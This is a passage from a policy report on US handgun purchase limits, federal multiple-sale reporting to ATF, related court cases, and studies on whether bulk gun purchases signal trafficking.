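Each state's records also cover only sales made in that state. The federal home-state rule is all that keeps a Maryland resident who has reached his limit from buying his next pistol over the counter in Virginia. If other courts follow the Fifth Circuit in rejecting that rule, limits like Maryland's would be much easier to evade, because a buyer could visit shops in several states and the police in each would not necessarily know about his purchases in the others.

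Buyers can presumably avoid a city's limit by shopping outside the city. For example, a customer who has bought his one handgun for the month in Los Angeles could drive to a neighbouring city, where only the state's limit of three applies.

### Private sales and exemptions

California and New Jersey cover private sales more fully than Virginia does. California requires most private buyers and sellers to go through a dealer, so the state can count their sales. Section 27535 exempts only some of these sales, such as transfers from an estate to its heirs and sales by people whom a court or state law has ordered to give up their guns. In Maryland, the limit applies to private sellers too, and the state can punish anyone who knowingly takes part in an illegal sale.

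All these laws need exceptions for people with good reasons to buy several guns. Maryland's basic exemptions are much like Virginia's original ones and cover police, jails, security companies, antiques, exchanges with the same seller and replacements for stolen guns. The next section of the Maryland General Assembly's *Article* lets the State Police approve further purchases for a collection, from an estate sale or for similar purposes. The buyer must list the guns and sign the application under penalty of perjury, with a dealer or police agency as witness.

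Maryland also lets someone buy two guns to get a discount the dealer offers only on multiple purchases. The buyer then may not buy another "during the following 30-day period". Any purchase already bars the buyer from another for 30 days, so this clause presumably means the 30 days after that. If so, the buyer gets the second gun early but still averages one a month.

Maryland's exemption for collectors is looser. Someone with "Designated Collector" status may receive more than one gun in 30 days. The application is free and takes five to ten minutes, and the State Police normally answer within seven to ten business days, according to their *Designated Firearms Collector*. Dealers still send the State Police an application for every pistol a collector buys, so a trafficker with a clean record who obtained the status would draw attention by buying six identical cheap pistols, an unusual purchase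 for a collector.

In New Jersey, the head of the State Police may exempt collectors, competitive shooters and people who inherit handguns from the state's handgun purchase limit, according to Giffords' *Bulk Gun Purchases in New Jersey*. Applicants must name the exemption they want and the particular handguns they plan to buy, according to Justia's *2024 New Jersey Revised Statutes* (2024). Competitive shooters must also need the guns for their sport.

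California exempts some buyers that the other states don't mention, including film companies that use guns in their productions and community colleges that train police. It exempts federally licensed collectors only if they also hold a current certificate of eligibility from the state.

Unlike Virginia, Maryland and California don't exempt people from their limits simply for having a concealed handgun permit. California now allows three times as many guns as Virginia, but a Californian with a permit can still buy only three a month unless another exemption applies.

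### California goes from one gun to three

California reached its present limit after two decades of tightening and one defeat in court. The 1999 law covered only handguns and other concealable firearms, and allowed one in 30 days. Governor Jerry Brown vetoed bills in 2016 and 2018 that would have extended it to all guns, according to the California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *AB 1078* (2025). His successor signed a series of extensions:

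- In 2019 the state added semi-automatic centrefire rifles.
- In 2022 it added all other firearms, along with unfinished parts for making them.
- In 2023 it voted to end the exemption for private sales.

The courts stopped enforcement before the last of these changes was due to take effect in January 2025. According to *IMPORTANT! New Guidance on “1 in 30” Law* (2024), a notice from the gun owners' group CRPA to its members, the state changed the computer system that dealers use to submit sales in August 2024 so that they could enter several guns for one customer in a single transaction. Because every dealer already used this system, the state could stop applying the limit everywhere at once.

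For the next year and a half, Californians could buy as many guns as they liked. The state's Department of Justice cited this in support of the new bill, telling the Senate committee that a limit of three would stop people from stockpiling weapons in a short time. Gun Owners of California, which opposed the bill, called it "a legislative snub to the ruling" and doubted that a higher number would satisfy the courts. In the committee's summary of their arguments, neither side explained why the number should be three. Legislators seem to have chosen it because it might survive in court, and there is no sign that they based it on an estimate of how many guns a trafficker needs.

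Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in October 2025. According to the California Department of Justice's *New and Amended Firearms/Weapons Laws* (2026), the new limit began on April 1, 2026, and dealers must post a warning about it in their shops. An earlier draft would have restored the one-gun limit if the state won an appeal to the Supreme Court, but the section now in force has no such clause.

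The one-handgun-a-month limits in Los Angeles and Inglewood are older than California's. The gun-rights writer Edwards pointed out in *SoCal Cities Sued Over Handgun Rationing Scheme* (2026) that the court ruling against the state law did not repeal them. Bloomberg Government's *California Cities Challenged Over One-Gun-a-Month Purchase Rules* (2026) reported that a National Guard member and two gun-rights groups sued both cities on June 3, 2026.

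### Former limits and failed bills

South Carolina restricted bulk purchases 18 years before Virginia, which the California committee called the first state to do so. In 1975 a television network portrayed South Carolina as the main source of handguns used in New York City crime, and legislators responded with a limit of one handgun in 30 days, according to NRA-ILA. Virginia passed its law in 1993 after a similar embarrassment. South Carolina repealed its limit in 2004.

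NRA-ILA argues that South Carolina's law failed because violent crime in the state rose 126 percent over roughly the next two decades, compared with 25 percent in the New York area. But South Carolina passed the law because guns were leaving the state, so crime within the state is a weak measure of whether the law worked. Judging Virginia's limit by Virginia's crime rate has the same problem.

The District of Columbia limited registration instead of sales. Residents had to register every gun with the police, and section 7-2502.03(e) of the D.C. Code barred the police chief from registering more than one pistol per person in any 30-day period. A resident who got a second pistol within that period could not legally keep it, even if it came from another shop or a friend. New residents could register several pistols if they had lawfully owned them elsewhere for at least six months. A federal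 appeals court struck down the rule in 2015.

Members of Congress have proposed a national limit several times. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, Senator Edward Kennedy and Representative Peter Rodino proposed a maximum of two handguns a year, along with police permits and a 21-day wait. In 1993, Representative Robert Torricelli proposed a limit of one handgun in 30 days, with penalties of up to a year in prison and a $1,000 fine. He reintroduced the bill in the next Congress. None of these bills passed.

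A national limit would remove the advantage of buying in a state that has no limit. It would also need a national count of each buyer's handgun purchases, which the ban on centralising dealers' records would hinder. Unless Congress lifted that ban or had the states keep the count, a federal limit might have to rely on what each dealer knew about a buyer's purchases.

State legislators have shown little recent interest in new limits. Giffords' *Gun Law Trendwatch* (2026) lists gun-control laws that a dozen states passed in roughly the first eight months of 2026, and none of them is a purchase limit. A 2022 bill in New Jersey would have loosened the state's existing limit by cutting the period from 30 days to 14, but the 30-day rule is still law. Gun-rights groups are asking a federal court to strike it down and were still filing briefs on November 23, 2026, according to the docket in Firearms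 Policy Coalition's *Struck v. Davenport*.

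## What do federal multiple-sale reports do?

Federal law doesn't limit how many handguns a customer who passes the background check may buy, though state or local law may. If a customer buys two or more from the same dealer within five business days, the dealer must report the sale to ATF and the police.

Apart from these reports, dealers keep most records of gun sales themselves. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 923. Licensing*, the government may require dealers to submit reports about their sales records only where that section expressly allows it, as it does for multiple sales.

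### From ATF rule to federal statute

ATF introduced the reports by regulation in the 1970s. Studies had shown that criminals often used handguns from multiple sales, according to a 2009 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. Multiple-sale reports were meant to help the authorities "monitor and deter illegal interstate commerce" in handguns by people without a dealer's licence, according to an earlier GAO report quoted by Giffords.

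Congress wrote the requirement into statute in 1986, in the Firearm Owners' Protection Act. Judge Henderson (2013) explained in *National Shooting Sports Foundation v. Jones* that the act was meant to reduce the burden of regulation on law-abiding gun owners. The same act prohibited any rule that would set up a gun registry, so Congress evidently didn't regard the handgun reports as one. Because the requirement is now statutory, ATF cannot abolish it without Congress.

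The Brady Act of 1993, best known for creating the federal background check, restricted what police may do with the reports they receive.

### One report, from the counter to the files

If a man buys a pistol from a dealer on Monday and a revolver from the same dealer on Friday, the dealer must report a multiple sale before closing on Friday. If the man buys a third handgun there the following Monday, the dealer must report that too. ATF's *Reporting multiple sales or other disposition of pistols and revolvers*, the regulation that implements the statute, gives both examples.

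According to ATF, a business day is any day on which the dealer does business under their licence, whether or not state offices are open. Two purchases made the same number of days apart can therefore require a report at one shop but not at another. If a shop opens from Monday to Saturday and sells a buyer a handgun on Monday, Saturday is the sixth business day, so selling that buyer a second handgun that Saturday triggers no report. At a shop that opens only at weekends, the fifth business day comes two weeks after the first.

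The reporting requirement covers sales to anyone without a federal gun licence. It doesn't apply when a dealer returns handguns to the person who brought them in, such as when a customer redeems two pistols from a pawnshop.

The dealer reports the sale on Form 3310.4. In the version drafted as ATF's *Report of Multiple Sale or Other Disposition of Pistols and Revolvers* (2018), he records:

- his own licence number, name and address, and the location of the gun show if he made the sale at one
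- each handgun's serial number, maker, importer, model, calibre, type and date of transfer
- the buyer's name, address, sex, race, ethnicity, and date and place of birth
- the type and number of the buyer's identification, and the state that issued it
- the business or association the buyer represents, if any
- whether the sale adds to an earlier multiple sale
- the police agency that will receive a copy

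The dealer doesn't have to find out why the customer wants several handguns. ATF estimates that the form takes 15 minutes to fill in. At that rate, dealers spent about 140,000 hours on the reports they filed in 2023.

The form has three copies, and the rules for keeping them differ:

| Who holds the copy | How long they keep it |
|---|---|
| ATF's National Tracing Center | The statute sets no limit |
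| State or local police | No more than 20 days, unless the law bars the buyer from having a gun |
| The dealer | At least five years, attached to the buyer's purchase form |

The police may not disclose a report about a lawful buyer to anyone. Every six months they must certify to the US Attorney General that they have kept the reports confidential and destroyed them on time.

A dealer can easily miss a multiple sale when different employees serve the same customer on different days. In *Best Business Practices for the Timely Submission of Multiple Handgun Sales Reports*, a guide for the gun industry's trade association, Nelson advises shops to keep a simple log of handgun buyers and check the previous five business days every evening. He notes that late and missing reports are among the violations ATF finds most often in dealer inspections. Inspectors bring a list of the reports the shop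 has filed to compare with the shop's own records. But the statute generally allows only one routine inspection in any 12 months, and an inspector may discover a missing report long after the guns have left the shop.

### Leads and faster traces

ATF can use a suspicious report to look into a buyer before any known crime has been committed with the guns, while the buyer may still have them. Details about the buyer sometimes matter as much as the number of guns. ATF officials told GAO that they had become suspicious when older women bought several AK-type rifles, or when people who seemed to know little about guns bought them from a written shopping list. A report gives the buyer's age and sex, but a dealer would have to notice the shopping list.

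The reports also speed up traces, because ATF can go straight to the shop that reported selling the gun. A trace typically took ten to twelve days in 2011, according to an ATF declaration that Henderson cited. Traces of guns recovered in Mexico averaged about 14 days in fiscal years 2004 to 2008.

Officials told GAO that a lead is most useful in the first few days after police seize a gun, because traffickers often change the people they work with and a straw buyer whom investigators find later may no longer be connected to the trafficker who hired him.

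A report can also reveal more than an ordinary trace, because it lists the other handguns the buyer bought with the recovered one. If police recover one pistol from a purchase of eight, investigators immediately have serial numbers for the other seven.

### Purchases that nobody reports

Dealers have to report only their own sales. Law enforcement officials told GAO that traffickers know this and avoid the reports by spreading their purchases among several dealers. Purchases from one dealer also go unreported if the buyer leaves enough time between them.

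Dealers cannot close this gap themselves, because they cannot see what a customer bought elsewhere. The federal background check doesn't close it either. According to Giffords, the FBI must destroy its records of completed checks after 24 hours, so investigators cannot search them for repeat buyers. A state with a central record of sales, such as Maryland or California, can see one buyer's purchases from different shops.

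The reports therefore work best for catching traffickers who are careless, in a hurry or unaware of the rule. A ring also avoids reports if each of its straw buyers purchases only one handgun, and so does anyone who buys from private sellers.

Even when a report arrives on time, federal law doesn't require ATF or the police to investigate it, as Giffords points out. The sale is already complete by then, and ATF, unlike the Virginia State Police, has no power to refuse a sale based on the number of guns.

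### Rifles on the Mexican border

The handgun rule was designed around the guns that American criminals preferred. By the late 2000s, Mexican drug cartels wanted semi-automatic rifles, and dealers didn't have to report multiple sales of those.

The cartels seemed to get much of their supply from American shops. GAO found that 87 percent of the guns that Mexican authorities seized and ATF traced in fiscal years 2004 to 2008 came from the United States. Texas, California and Arizona were the main source states. Mexico submitted for tracing only about a quarter of the nearly 30,000 guns it seized in 2008, so the origin of the rest is less certain.

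The Justice Department's inspector general recommended in 2010 that ATF look for a way to require reports on long guns, meaning rifles and shotguns. According to Henderson, the inspector general had found that long guns rose from 20 percent of crime guns recovered in Mexico in fiscal year 2004 to 48 percent in 2009. Long guns also tended to have a shorter time to crime than handguns, and the cartels were obtaining them in multiple sales.

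ATF used its existing power to demand information from dealers' records by letter, without asking Congress to change the statute. In July 2011 it wrote to dealers and pawnbrokers in Arizona, California, New Mexico and Texas, about 8,500 licensees according to Courthouse News' *Uncle Sam Can Get Gun Sale Reports*. From August 14 they had to report any customer who, within five business days, bought two or more semi-automatic rifles that fire ammunition larger than .22 calibre and accept a detachable magazine. These rifles include the common AR-15.

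Dealers report these sales on Form 3310.12, again before closing time on the day of the sale. ATF instructs them to send one copy to the tracing centre and recommends that they keep the other. It doesn't tell them to send a copy to the police, though they must do so with handgun reports.

The NSSF and two gun dealers sued within weeks of the letter. They lost in the district court in January 2012 and in the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia in May 2013.

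The plaintiffs mainly argued that ATF had exceeded its power to demand information by letter. Such a letter may demand only information that dealers already have to record. The plaintiffs said dealers didn't have to record whether a rifle was semi-automatic, whether it took a detachable magazine or how many days had passed between two sales to the same person.

Henderson answered that the plaintiffs had confused the conditions for filing a report with its contents. A dealer has to know that a rifle is semi-automatic to decide whether he must file, but he doesn't write that on the form. The information he does write, such as the buyer's name and the serial number, is already in his records. The court also rejected the argument that ATF had chosen the dealers arbitrarily.

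Henderson found the statute clear on the main point, so she didn't need to defer to ATF's interpretation of it. That makes her ruling easier to defend, because the Supreme Court ended such deference to federal agencies in 2024.

Also in 2024, ATF extended the requirement to licensed manufacturers and importers in the same four states, starting October 1. Until then, a manufacturer that sold several rifles directly to a customer didn't have to report the sale, although a shop selling the same rifles did.

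### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The rifle reports have a weaker legal basis than the handgun reports. ATF's letters require them only until the agency gives written notice to stop, so a new administration could end them without new legislation or a change in regulations.

Another programme that relied on demand letters, Demand 2, has already ended. Since 2000, ATF had used it to require special reports from dealers who had sold at least 25 guns that police recovered and traced within three years of sale. In June 2025, The Outdoor Wire (2025) published an NSSF statement that ATF was ending the programme. The NSSF welcomed the decision on behalf of dealers who, it said, had obeyed the law and had no part in the crimes. In response, Smoking Gun's *ATF stops monitoring dealers who sell the most crime guns* presented an analysis by the gun-control group Brady, which found that ATF had previously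 cited many of the roughly 1,500 dealers on its lists for breaking federal gun laws.

ATF still described the rifle reports as mandatory in January 2026. That spring the agency released 34 final and proposed rules to reduce what it called burdens on law-abiding gun owners and businesses (ATF, 2026). None of them changes the duty to report multiple sales, judging by the summaries in *ATFs New Rules* (2026), a list by RocketFFL, a company that trains gun dealers.

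ATF's proposal in the Federal Register (2026), the government's official journal, would let dealers discard most sales records after 20 or 30 years. Dealers must now keep those records until they go out of business. The proposal would leave the five-year period for multiple-sale reports unchanged and add the rifle form to the regulation beside the handgun form, which ATF describes as a clarification. The addition suggests that ATF had no immediate plan to abolish the rifle form, but the duty to file one would still depend on the letters.

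### How many reports, and how many cases?

Dealers filed nearly 4.4 million multiple-sale reports from 2016 to 2023, covering more than 10.1 million guns. The table shows the yearly counts from ATF's *Firearm Commerce Updates and New Analysis* (January 2025) alongside the agency's minimum estimate of all retail sales by licensed dealers.

| Year | Reports | Guns reported | All guns sold by dealers (minimum estimate) |
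|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 499,365 | 1,142,020 | not given |
| 2017 | 462,816 | 1,066,525 | 12,642,830 |
| 2018 | 464,626 | 1,082,497 | 12,361,223 |
| 2019 | 486,657 | 1,136,130 | 12,447,184 |
| 2020 | 625,411 | 1,412,896 | 20,489,908 |
| 2021 | 677,040 | 1,558,407 | 17,913,502 |
| 2022 | 606,200 | 1,423,214 | 15,755,072 |
| 2023 | 558,871 | 1,329,728 | 15,153,285 |

Giffords describes all 10.1 million guns as pistols and revolvers. ATF calls them only "firearms" and discusses the border rifle reports in the same passage, so the total may include rifles. Giffords counts more than 40,000 rifle reports from 2016 to 2020. They covered over 95,000 rifles, less than 2 percent of the guns reported in those years. If that share held through 2023, dealers reported about 10 million handguns even if the total includes rifles.

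From 2017 to 2023, the reported guns amounted to about 8 percent of ATF's estimate of all dealer sales. The true share was probably lower because the estimate misses some sales and can count two pistols bought together as one.

Most of the buyers look like ordinary gun owners. Three-quarters of the reports for 2019 to 2023 were about buyers aged 35 or over, and only 6 percent were about buyers under 25. The reports averaged 2.3 guns each, so most probably covered just two.

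The clearest evidence that the reports produce cases comes from rifle reporting along the Mexican border. In its first eight months, ATF used the reports to open 120 investigations and recommended the prosecution of more than 100 people in 25 cases, according to Giffords, which cites a 2013 article by the Center for Public Integrity. If dealers filed rifle reports at the same rate then as in 2016 to 2020, ATF received about 5,300 in those eight months and opened one investigation for every 45 or so. That is a good result for a form that takes a dealer a few minutes. Handgun reports probably lead to investigations less often, because ATF chose the states and the type of rifle for rifle reporting to match what Mexican traffickers favoured. The figures also don't show how many people were convicted, and some of the investigations might have started without the reports.

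The evidence on handgun reports is less direct. ATF officials told GAO that multiple-sale information had provided "critical leads" in some investigations of trafficking to Mexico, and the inspector general concluded in 2010 that the reports gave ATF "timely, actionable leads". Neither statement shows how often a handgun report leads to a case. ATF told GAO that it didn't systematically track how many Mexican trafficking cases involved straw buyers, so its records were of limited help.

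Between 2017 and 2023, ATF traced 207,160 crime guns to a buyer who had acquired them in a multiple sale, according to Giffords. That was nearly 9 percent of all crime guns traced to a buyer, and the yearly number doubled over the period to 39,094. A multiple-sale report could have shortened each of these traces, but the count doesn't show how many days ATF saved or whether police caught anyone as a result.

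### Who reads half a million reports?

In 2023 ATF received more than 2,100 reports per working day. Spending five minutes on each would take about 46,600 hours a year, the work of roughly 26 full-time analysts. A national agency could staff that, and it could cut the work by using software to pick out large purchases and repeat buyers. Following up the suspicious reports would take far more staff, because an agent has to find the buyer, ask where the guns are and gather enough evidence to prove a crime.

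ATF has complained that it has too few analysts. In its national assessment of gun trafficking, ATF recommended creating an analytics division with full-time intelligence staff. Everyone who worked on the assessment also had another job, because the agency had no money for a permanent office.

ATF has also had few field staff. The Congressional Research Service's *Gun Trafficking and the Southwest Border* reports that in fiscal years 2006 and 2007, ATF assigned about 100 special agents and 25 inspectors to the south-west border, an area with about 6,700 licensed dealers. Those figures are old, but they suggest why ATF might not read a report of two pistols sold to a middle-aged man until one of the pistols turned up at a crime scene.

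More staff would help with the reports that dealers file, but not with purchases that traffickers spread among several dealers to avoid a report.

### The registry objection and the 20-day rule

Gun-rights groups object that the reports give the government a list of lawful gun owners. The NRA's lobbying arm, NRA-ILA, made this objection to the rifle reports in the title of its account of the court ruling, *Federal Court Upholds Obama/Holder Gun Registration Scheme* (2013).

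Calling the reports "registration" overstates what they do, because they omit more than nine in ten of the guns that dealers sell and all private sales. But the worry about registration has some basis, because each year ATF receives the names and addresses of hundreds of thousands of buyers, most of whom it has no particular reason to suspect, and the serial numbers of more than a million guns.

The 20-day rule protects those buyers from their local police but not from ATF, which receives the same information and has no statutory deadline for destroying it. The rule therefore does little to address fears of a federal registry. It makes more sense as a protection against leaks, because many police departments receive the reports and a list of homes with several handguns would be useful to a burglar.

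The rule makes the police copy useful to investigators only as an immediate alert. A detective might recognise a buyer's name in the first three weeks, but the department cannot keep the report to check whether the same person makes another large purchase two months later. It also won't have the report when most of the guns are recovered. According to the Federal Register, half of the crime guns that ATF traced to a buyer between 2017 and 2021 were recovered more than 1,293 days, or about three and a half years, after their retail sale.

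Police can still ask ATF for information from dealers' records, but they have to know which buyer or gun to ask about. That leaves mainly ATF to notice repeat buyers, and ATF says it lacks analysts. The exception for people barred from having guns helps little, because the background check should already have stopped them from buying.

Local police would have a better chance of noticing a pattern if they could keep their copies of the reports for 12 months, the retention period for Virginia's own records of multiple handgun sales. About 24 percent of the crime guns traced to a buyer from 2017 to 2021 had been sold within a year of their recovery, so police would still have the reports for many of the newest guns, which are the most likely to lead to an active trafficker.

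## How much trafficking depends on buying many handguns at once?

Purchase limits and multiple-sale reporting both rest on the assumption that handguns bought several at a time are more likely than others to reach criminals. Research from Maryland and California supports that assumption, though not strongly. Guns from multiple sales make up a large share of crime guns mostly because they make up a large share of all handguns sold. Some traffickers buy in bulk from dealers, but most of ATF's trafficking cases involve five guns or fewer, and many of the guns come from private sellers or thieves.

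### A fifth of crime guns

Estimates of the share of crime guns that come from multiple sales usually range from 20 to 25 percent. *Crime Gun Risk Factors* (Koper 2007) cites two ATF samples in which the share was 22 percent in 1999 and 20 percent in 2000. The 1999 sample consisted of 2,378 handguns that dealers sold and police recovered within the same year, only 5 percent of the handguns that 32 cities reported to ATF. Guns recovered so soon after sale are the most likely to have been trafficked, so the share among crime guns of all ages is probably lower. That share was nearly 9 percent from 2017 to 2023.

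In the 1999 sample, multiple sales also accounted for 51 percent of the handguns with obliterated serial numbers. People remove serial numbers to prevent tracing, so this looked like good evidence that traffickers bought in bulk. In the 2000 sample the figure was only 27 percent, still higher than the 20 percent for all handguns.

None of these figures shows whether a handgun from a multiple sale is more likely than any other handgun to turn up in a crime. Answering that requires records of the guns that never turned up in a crime as well as those that did, and Maryland is one of the few states that keep them. Koper took 235,011 handgun sales there between January 1990 and October 1999 and matched them, by make and serial number, to 7,575 guns that police around the country had recovered and reported to ATF by March 2000.

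The table covers sales made before Maryland's purchase limit took effect in October 1996. It uses the federal definition of a multiple sale, except that Koper had to count calendar days instead of business days.

| Type of sale | Handguns sold | Recovered by police | Chance of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple sale | 40,274 (22.3%) | 1,421 (22.0%) | 3.5% |
| Other sale | 139,970 (77.7%) | 5,041 (78.0%) | 3.6% |

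Multiple sales supplied 22 percent of the crime guns, the same as their share of all the handguns. When Koper widened the definition to any two handguns bought within 30 days, from any dealer, the guns bought in multiples were slightly less likely than others to be recovered (3.3 against 3.7 percent). The only sign of trafficking in these simple comparisons was that police recovered the crime guns from multiple sales sooner, after an average of 915 days, compared with 1,076 days for the rest.

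### Comparing similar buyers

These averages could hide a real difference. Maryland's bulk buyers tended to be older than other buyers, and more of them were white. Police recovered guns bought by older or white buyers less often. The risk of recovery fell by about 11 percent with each year of the buyer's age, until the late fifties. Many middle-aged collectors could therefore mask a few young traffickers.

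Koper used a statistical model to compare sales that were alike in other ways, including the buyer's age, sex, race and county, the type and price of the gun, and the dealer's location. The model produces a hazard ratio, which is the rate at which police recovered guns from multiple sales divided by the rate for similar guns sold singly. A ratio of 1.16 means a 16 percent higher rate. The ranges in brackets show the statistical uncertainty, and a range that includes 1 means chance could explain the difference.

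| Where police recovered the gun | All recoveries | Only guns found with someone other than the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the United States | 1.16 (1.06–1.27) | 1.23 (1.12–1.36) |
| Baltimore | 1.09 (0.92–1.31) | 1.23 (1.01–1.50) |
| Washington, D.C. | 1.39 (1.11–1.74) | 1.64 (1.23–2.18) |

The right-hand column is better evidence of trafficking, since a gun found with its own buyer has not been trafficked. The ratios are highest for Washington, whose handgun ban at the time gave traffickers a reason to bring handguns in from Maryland. One would expect this pattern if bulk buying mainly served markets with strict laws.

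Koper's summary gives the largest of the six estimates, that guns from multiple sales were "up to 64% more likely" to be used in crime. That estimate is based on only 233 recovered guns. Nearly two-thirds of the crime guns sold in Washington's Maryland suburbs turned up outside Washington, and for those guns a multiple sale made no significant difference.

Other warning signs were stronger. Nationally, a cheap handgun was 63 percent more likely to be recovered than a higher-quality one, and a gun was 60 percent more likely to be recovered if police had already recovered another of the buyer's guns. A gun from a dealer within five miles of Baltimore or Washington was twice as likely to be recovered as one from a dealer more than 20 miles from both.

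The adjusted figures are useful to investigators, because a multiple-sale report shows the buyer's age and where the buyer lives. A purchase limit applies to buyers of every age, so the unadjusted figures better indicate how many crime guns it might affect for each sale it prevents. By those figures, stopping multiple sales in Maryland affected no more crime guns than stopping the same number of single sales would have.

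The study may understate the risk. It could not include guns whose serial numbers had been destroyed, and traffickers are more likely than collectors to destroy them. Koper also warned that Maryland already had a waiting period and a ban on many cheap handguns, which may have deterred large-scale traffickers. In a state without such laws, bulk buying might be a stronger sign of trafficking.

### Same-day purchases in California

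Wright, Wintemute and Webster (2010), in *Factors Affecting a Recently Purchased Handgun’s Risk for Use in Crime*, tested the same idea on 180,321 handguns that California dealers sold in 1996, when the state had no monthly limit. They used a narrower measure of trafficking, counting a gun only if police recovered it within three years of its last sale by a dealer and found it with someone other than the buyer. Of the guns sold, 722 met both conditions, or about one in 250.

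Handguns bought with at least one other on the same day had an odds ratio of 1.33 (range 1.08 to 1.63) compared with handguns bought singly. An odds ratio is the odds of an outcome in one group divided by the odds in another. For rare events such as these, it is close to a ratio of risks, so same-day purchases were about a third riskier than single purchases. This is similar to Koper's results.

The increase disappeared when Wright and colleagues counted every handgun bought within 30 days of another, the definition that one-handgun-a-month laws use. Someone who buys a pistol on the 1st and another on the 20th is apparently no more likely to be a trafficker than someone who buys just one. A 30-day limit still blocks the second purchase, because traffickers could easily wait out a shorter limit. Under a limit of one handgun a day, for example, a trafficker could buy ten in ten days. The longer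 period makes the law harder to evade, but it also puts most of the law's burden on buyers who pose no extra risk.

As in Maryland, other signs were more informative. The odds ratio was 4.28 for handguns that sold new for $150 or less, 4.09 for handguns from dealers whose customers failed background checks unusually often, and 2.02 for handguns bought by women, who Koper suspects act as straw buyers more often than men do.

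A purchase limit also changes who buys in bulk. After Maryland's limit took effect, multiple sales fell from 22 to 10 percent of handgun sales. Most of the remaining bulk buyers were registered collectors, and police were less likely to recover their guns. A later California study, *Purchaser, firearm, and retailer characteristics associated with crime gun recovery*, looked at people who had acquired more than 12 handguns in the previous year, which by then only police officers and a few other groups could lawfully do. Their handguns were less likely than others to turn up in violent crimes but 2.38 times as likely to turn up in weapons offences. A lawful bulk purchase is therefore an even less reliable sign of trafficking in a state with a limit than in a state without one.

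### Why most reported buyers are not traffickers

Reports to ATF on every multiple sale in Koper's table would have covered 40,274 handguns. By March 2000, three to ten years after the sales, police had recovered 1,421 of them, leaving 38,853, or 96.5 percent, unrecovered.

Counting buyers instead of guns gives a similar answer. Recent multiple-sale reports average 2.3 guns each. If the same was true in Maryland, dealers there made about 17,500 multiple sales. Even if each of the 1,421 recovered guns came from a different sale, only 8 percent of the sales led to a recovery. Some of the recovered guns had been stolen from their owners, and police found at least 12 percent of Maryland's crime guns with the person who had last bought them from a dealer. So the share of buyers who were traffickers must have been even smaller, unless many traffickers' guns were never recovered.

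Even Koper's highest estimate, a 64 percent increase in risk per gun, would raise a 3.6 percent chance of recovery to only about 6 percent, leaving 94 of every 100 guns unrecovered. Because trafficking is rare, most of the people a warning sign identifies will not be traffickers unless the sign multiplies the risk many times over.

In a conference abstract, Wright, Wintemute and Romero reported on 45,412 handguns that Californians bought in multiples in 1996, using the 30-day definition. By the end of 1999, 430 of them, fewer than one in 100, had been linked to a crime. The risk was about three times as high for handguns that cost less than $150 new, and 1.7 times as high if the buyer had bought handguns only in multiples that year. Even so, the figures imply that fewer than 3 in 100 of the cheap guns were linked to a crime.

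In Koper's national results, guns from multiple sales made up 22 percent of crime guns, and their risk of recovery by police was 16 percent higher than that of similar guns sold singly. If the risk had been the same, police would have recovered about 1,225 of them instead of 1,421, a difference of about 200 guns, or 3 percent of all the crime guns in the table. A limit could in principle prevent more than that, since some of the other 1,225 were probably trafficked too. But it is unlikely to remove the whole 22 percent, because most of those guns had buyers who could have bought them one at a time.

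The reports can still help investigators despite the low rate of trafficking. An analyst can set aside a retired man who bought two expensive revolvers, look first at a 22-year-old who bought six cheap pistols, and compare the reports with gun traces. ATF's *Following the Gun* (2000) reviewed 1,530 trafficking investigations that the agency began between July 1996 and December 1998. Agents had started 448 of them by analysing trace data, multiple-sale records or both. The low rate is a more serious objection to treating a report by itself as grounds for suspicion.

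### How traffickers get their guns

ATF has twice surveyed its agents on a large scale about their trafficking cases. The first survey is in *Following the Gun*, and the second is in ATF's *National Firearms Commerce and Trafficking Assessment*, whose third volume covers 9,708 closed investigations that began between 2017 and 2021.

The table compares the two. The later figures come from ATF's *Type and Volume of Firearms Trafficked*, a chapter of that volume, and cover the 7,778 cases for which agents could count or estimate the guns. They exclude one very large case that involved almost entirely silencers and silencer parts, which federal law counts as firearms. The percentages add up to more than 100 because a case can involve several channels.

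| Channel | Cases, 1996–98 | Guns, 1996–98 | Cases, 2017–21 | Guns, 2017–21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw purchasing | almost half | nearly 26,000 (31%) | 3,305 (42%) | 37,749 (30%) |
| Dealing without a licence | about a fifth | almost 23,000 (27%) | 3,403 (44%) | 68,388 (54%) |
| Trafficking by licensed dealers | 133 (9%) | over 40,000 (48%) | 136 (2%) | 7,795 (6%) |
| Theft from licensed dealers | over a quarter, for all theft | over 9,000 (11%), for theft from dealers and homes | 1,452 (19%) | 20,202 (16%) |
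| Theft from private owners | included above | included above | 664 (9%) | 9,319 (7%) |
| Making guns without a licence | not given | not given | 252 (3%) | 8,814 (7%) |

Purchase limits most directly target straw purchasing, which accounted for about 30 percent of the guns in both periods. They can also affect some unlicensed dealing, but the figures don't separate the unlicensed dealers a limit would affect from those it wouldn't. A limit on licensed dealers' sales would slow someone who buys ten pistols in his own name and sells them on the street, but not someone who buys used guns through private advertisements and resells them.

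Of the later cases in which agents identified the kind of gun, 66 percent involved new guns and 40 percent involved secondhand guns. The share involving new guns rose from 61 percent in 2017 to 73 percent in 2021. Traffickers evidently still rely heavily on new guns from shops, which supports acting at the point of sale.

However, the cases may exaggerate the importance of dealers. ATF finds many traffickers through traces and multiple-sale reports, and both lead to people who bought from dealers. Traffickers who buy secondhand guns from private sellers leave far fewer records, so more of them probably go undetected.

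### Most cases are small

The typical trafficking case involves far fewer guns than Edward Daily's 150. Half of the later cases involved four guns or fewer, and the average was 16. Straw-purchase cases averaged 11 guns, compared with 37 in the earlier survey. Cases that brought guns into New York from other states averaged just under ten.

A few large cases account for most of the guns:

| Guns in the case | Share of cases | Share of guns |
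|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 57% | 8% |
| 6–20 | 27% | 18% |
| More than 20 | 16% | 74% |

A purchase limit would do little about small trafficking cases, because someone who sells four pistols a year can buy them three months apart. It is better suited to large cases, because a trafficker who wants 50 guns has to buy quickly or recruit help, unless he gets them from someone other than a dealer.

ATF counted the guns in each case, not in each purchase, so we can't tell from these figures how many traffickers bought in bulk. Individual cases show that some did. Everytown (2026) describes six people who moved more than 60 guns from Mississippi to the Chicago area. One of them bought about 23 nearly identical Glock pistols from a single dealer, in five transactions between April and July 2022. Everytown argues that the dealer should have recognised this as trafficking.

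Under a limit of one handgun in 30 days, that buyer could have bought at most five pistols in those four months. If all six people could have passed a background check, they could have bought 30 between them. So a limit could have cut the group's supply substantially, at least until the group recruited more people.

### Twenty-four handguns in a month

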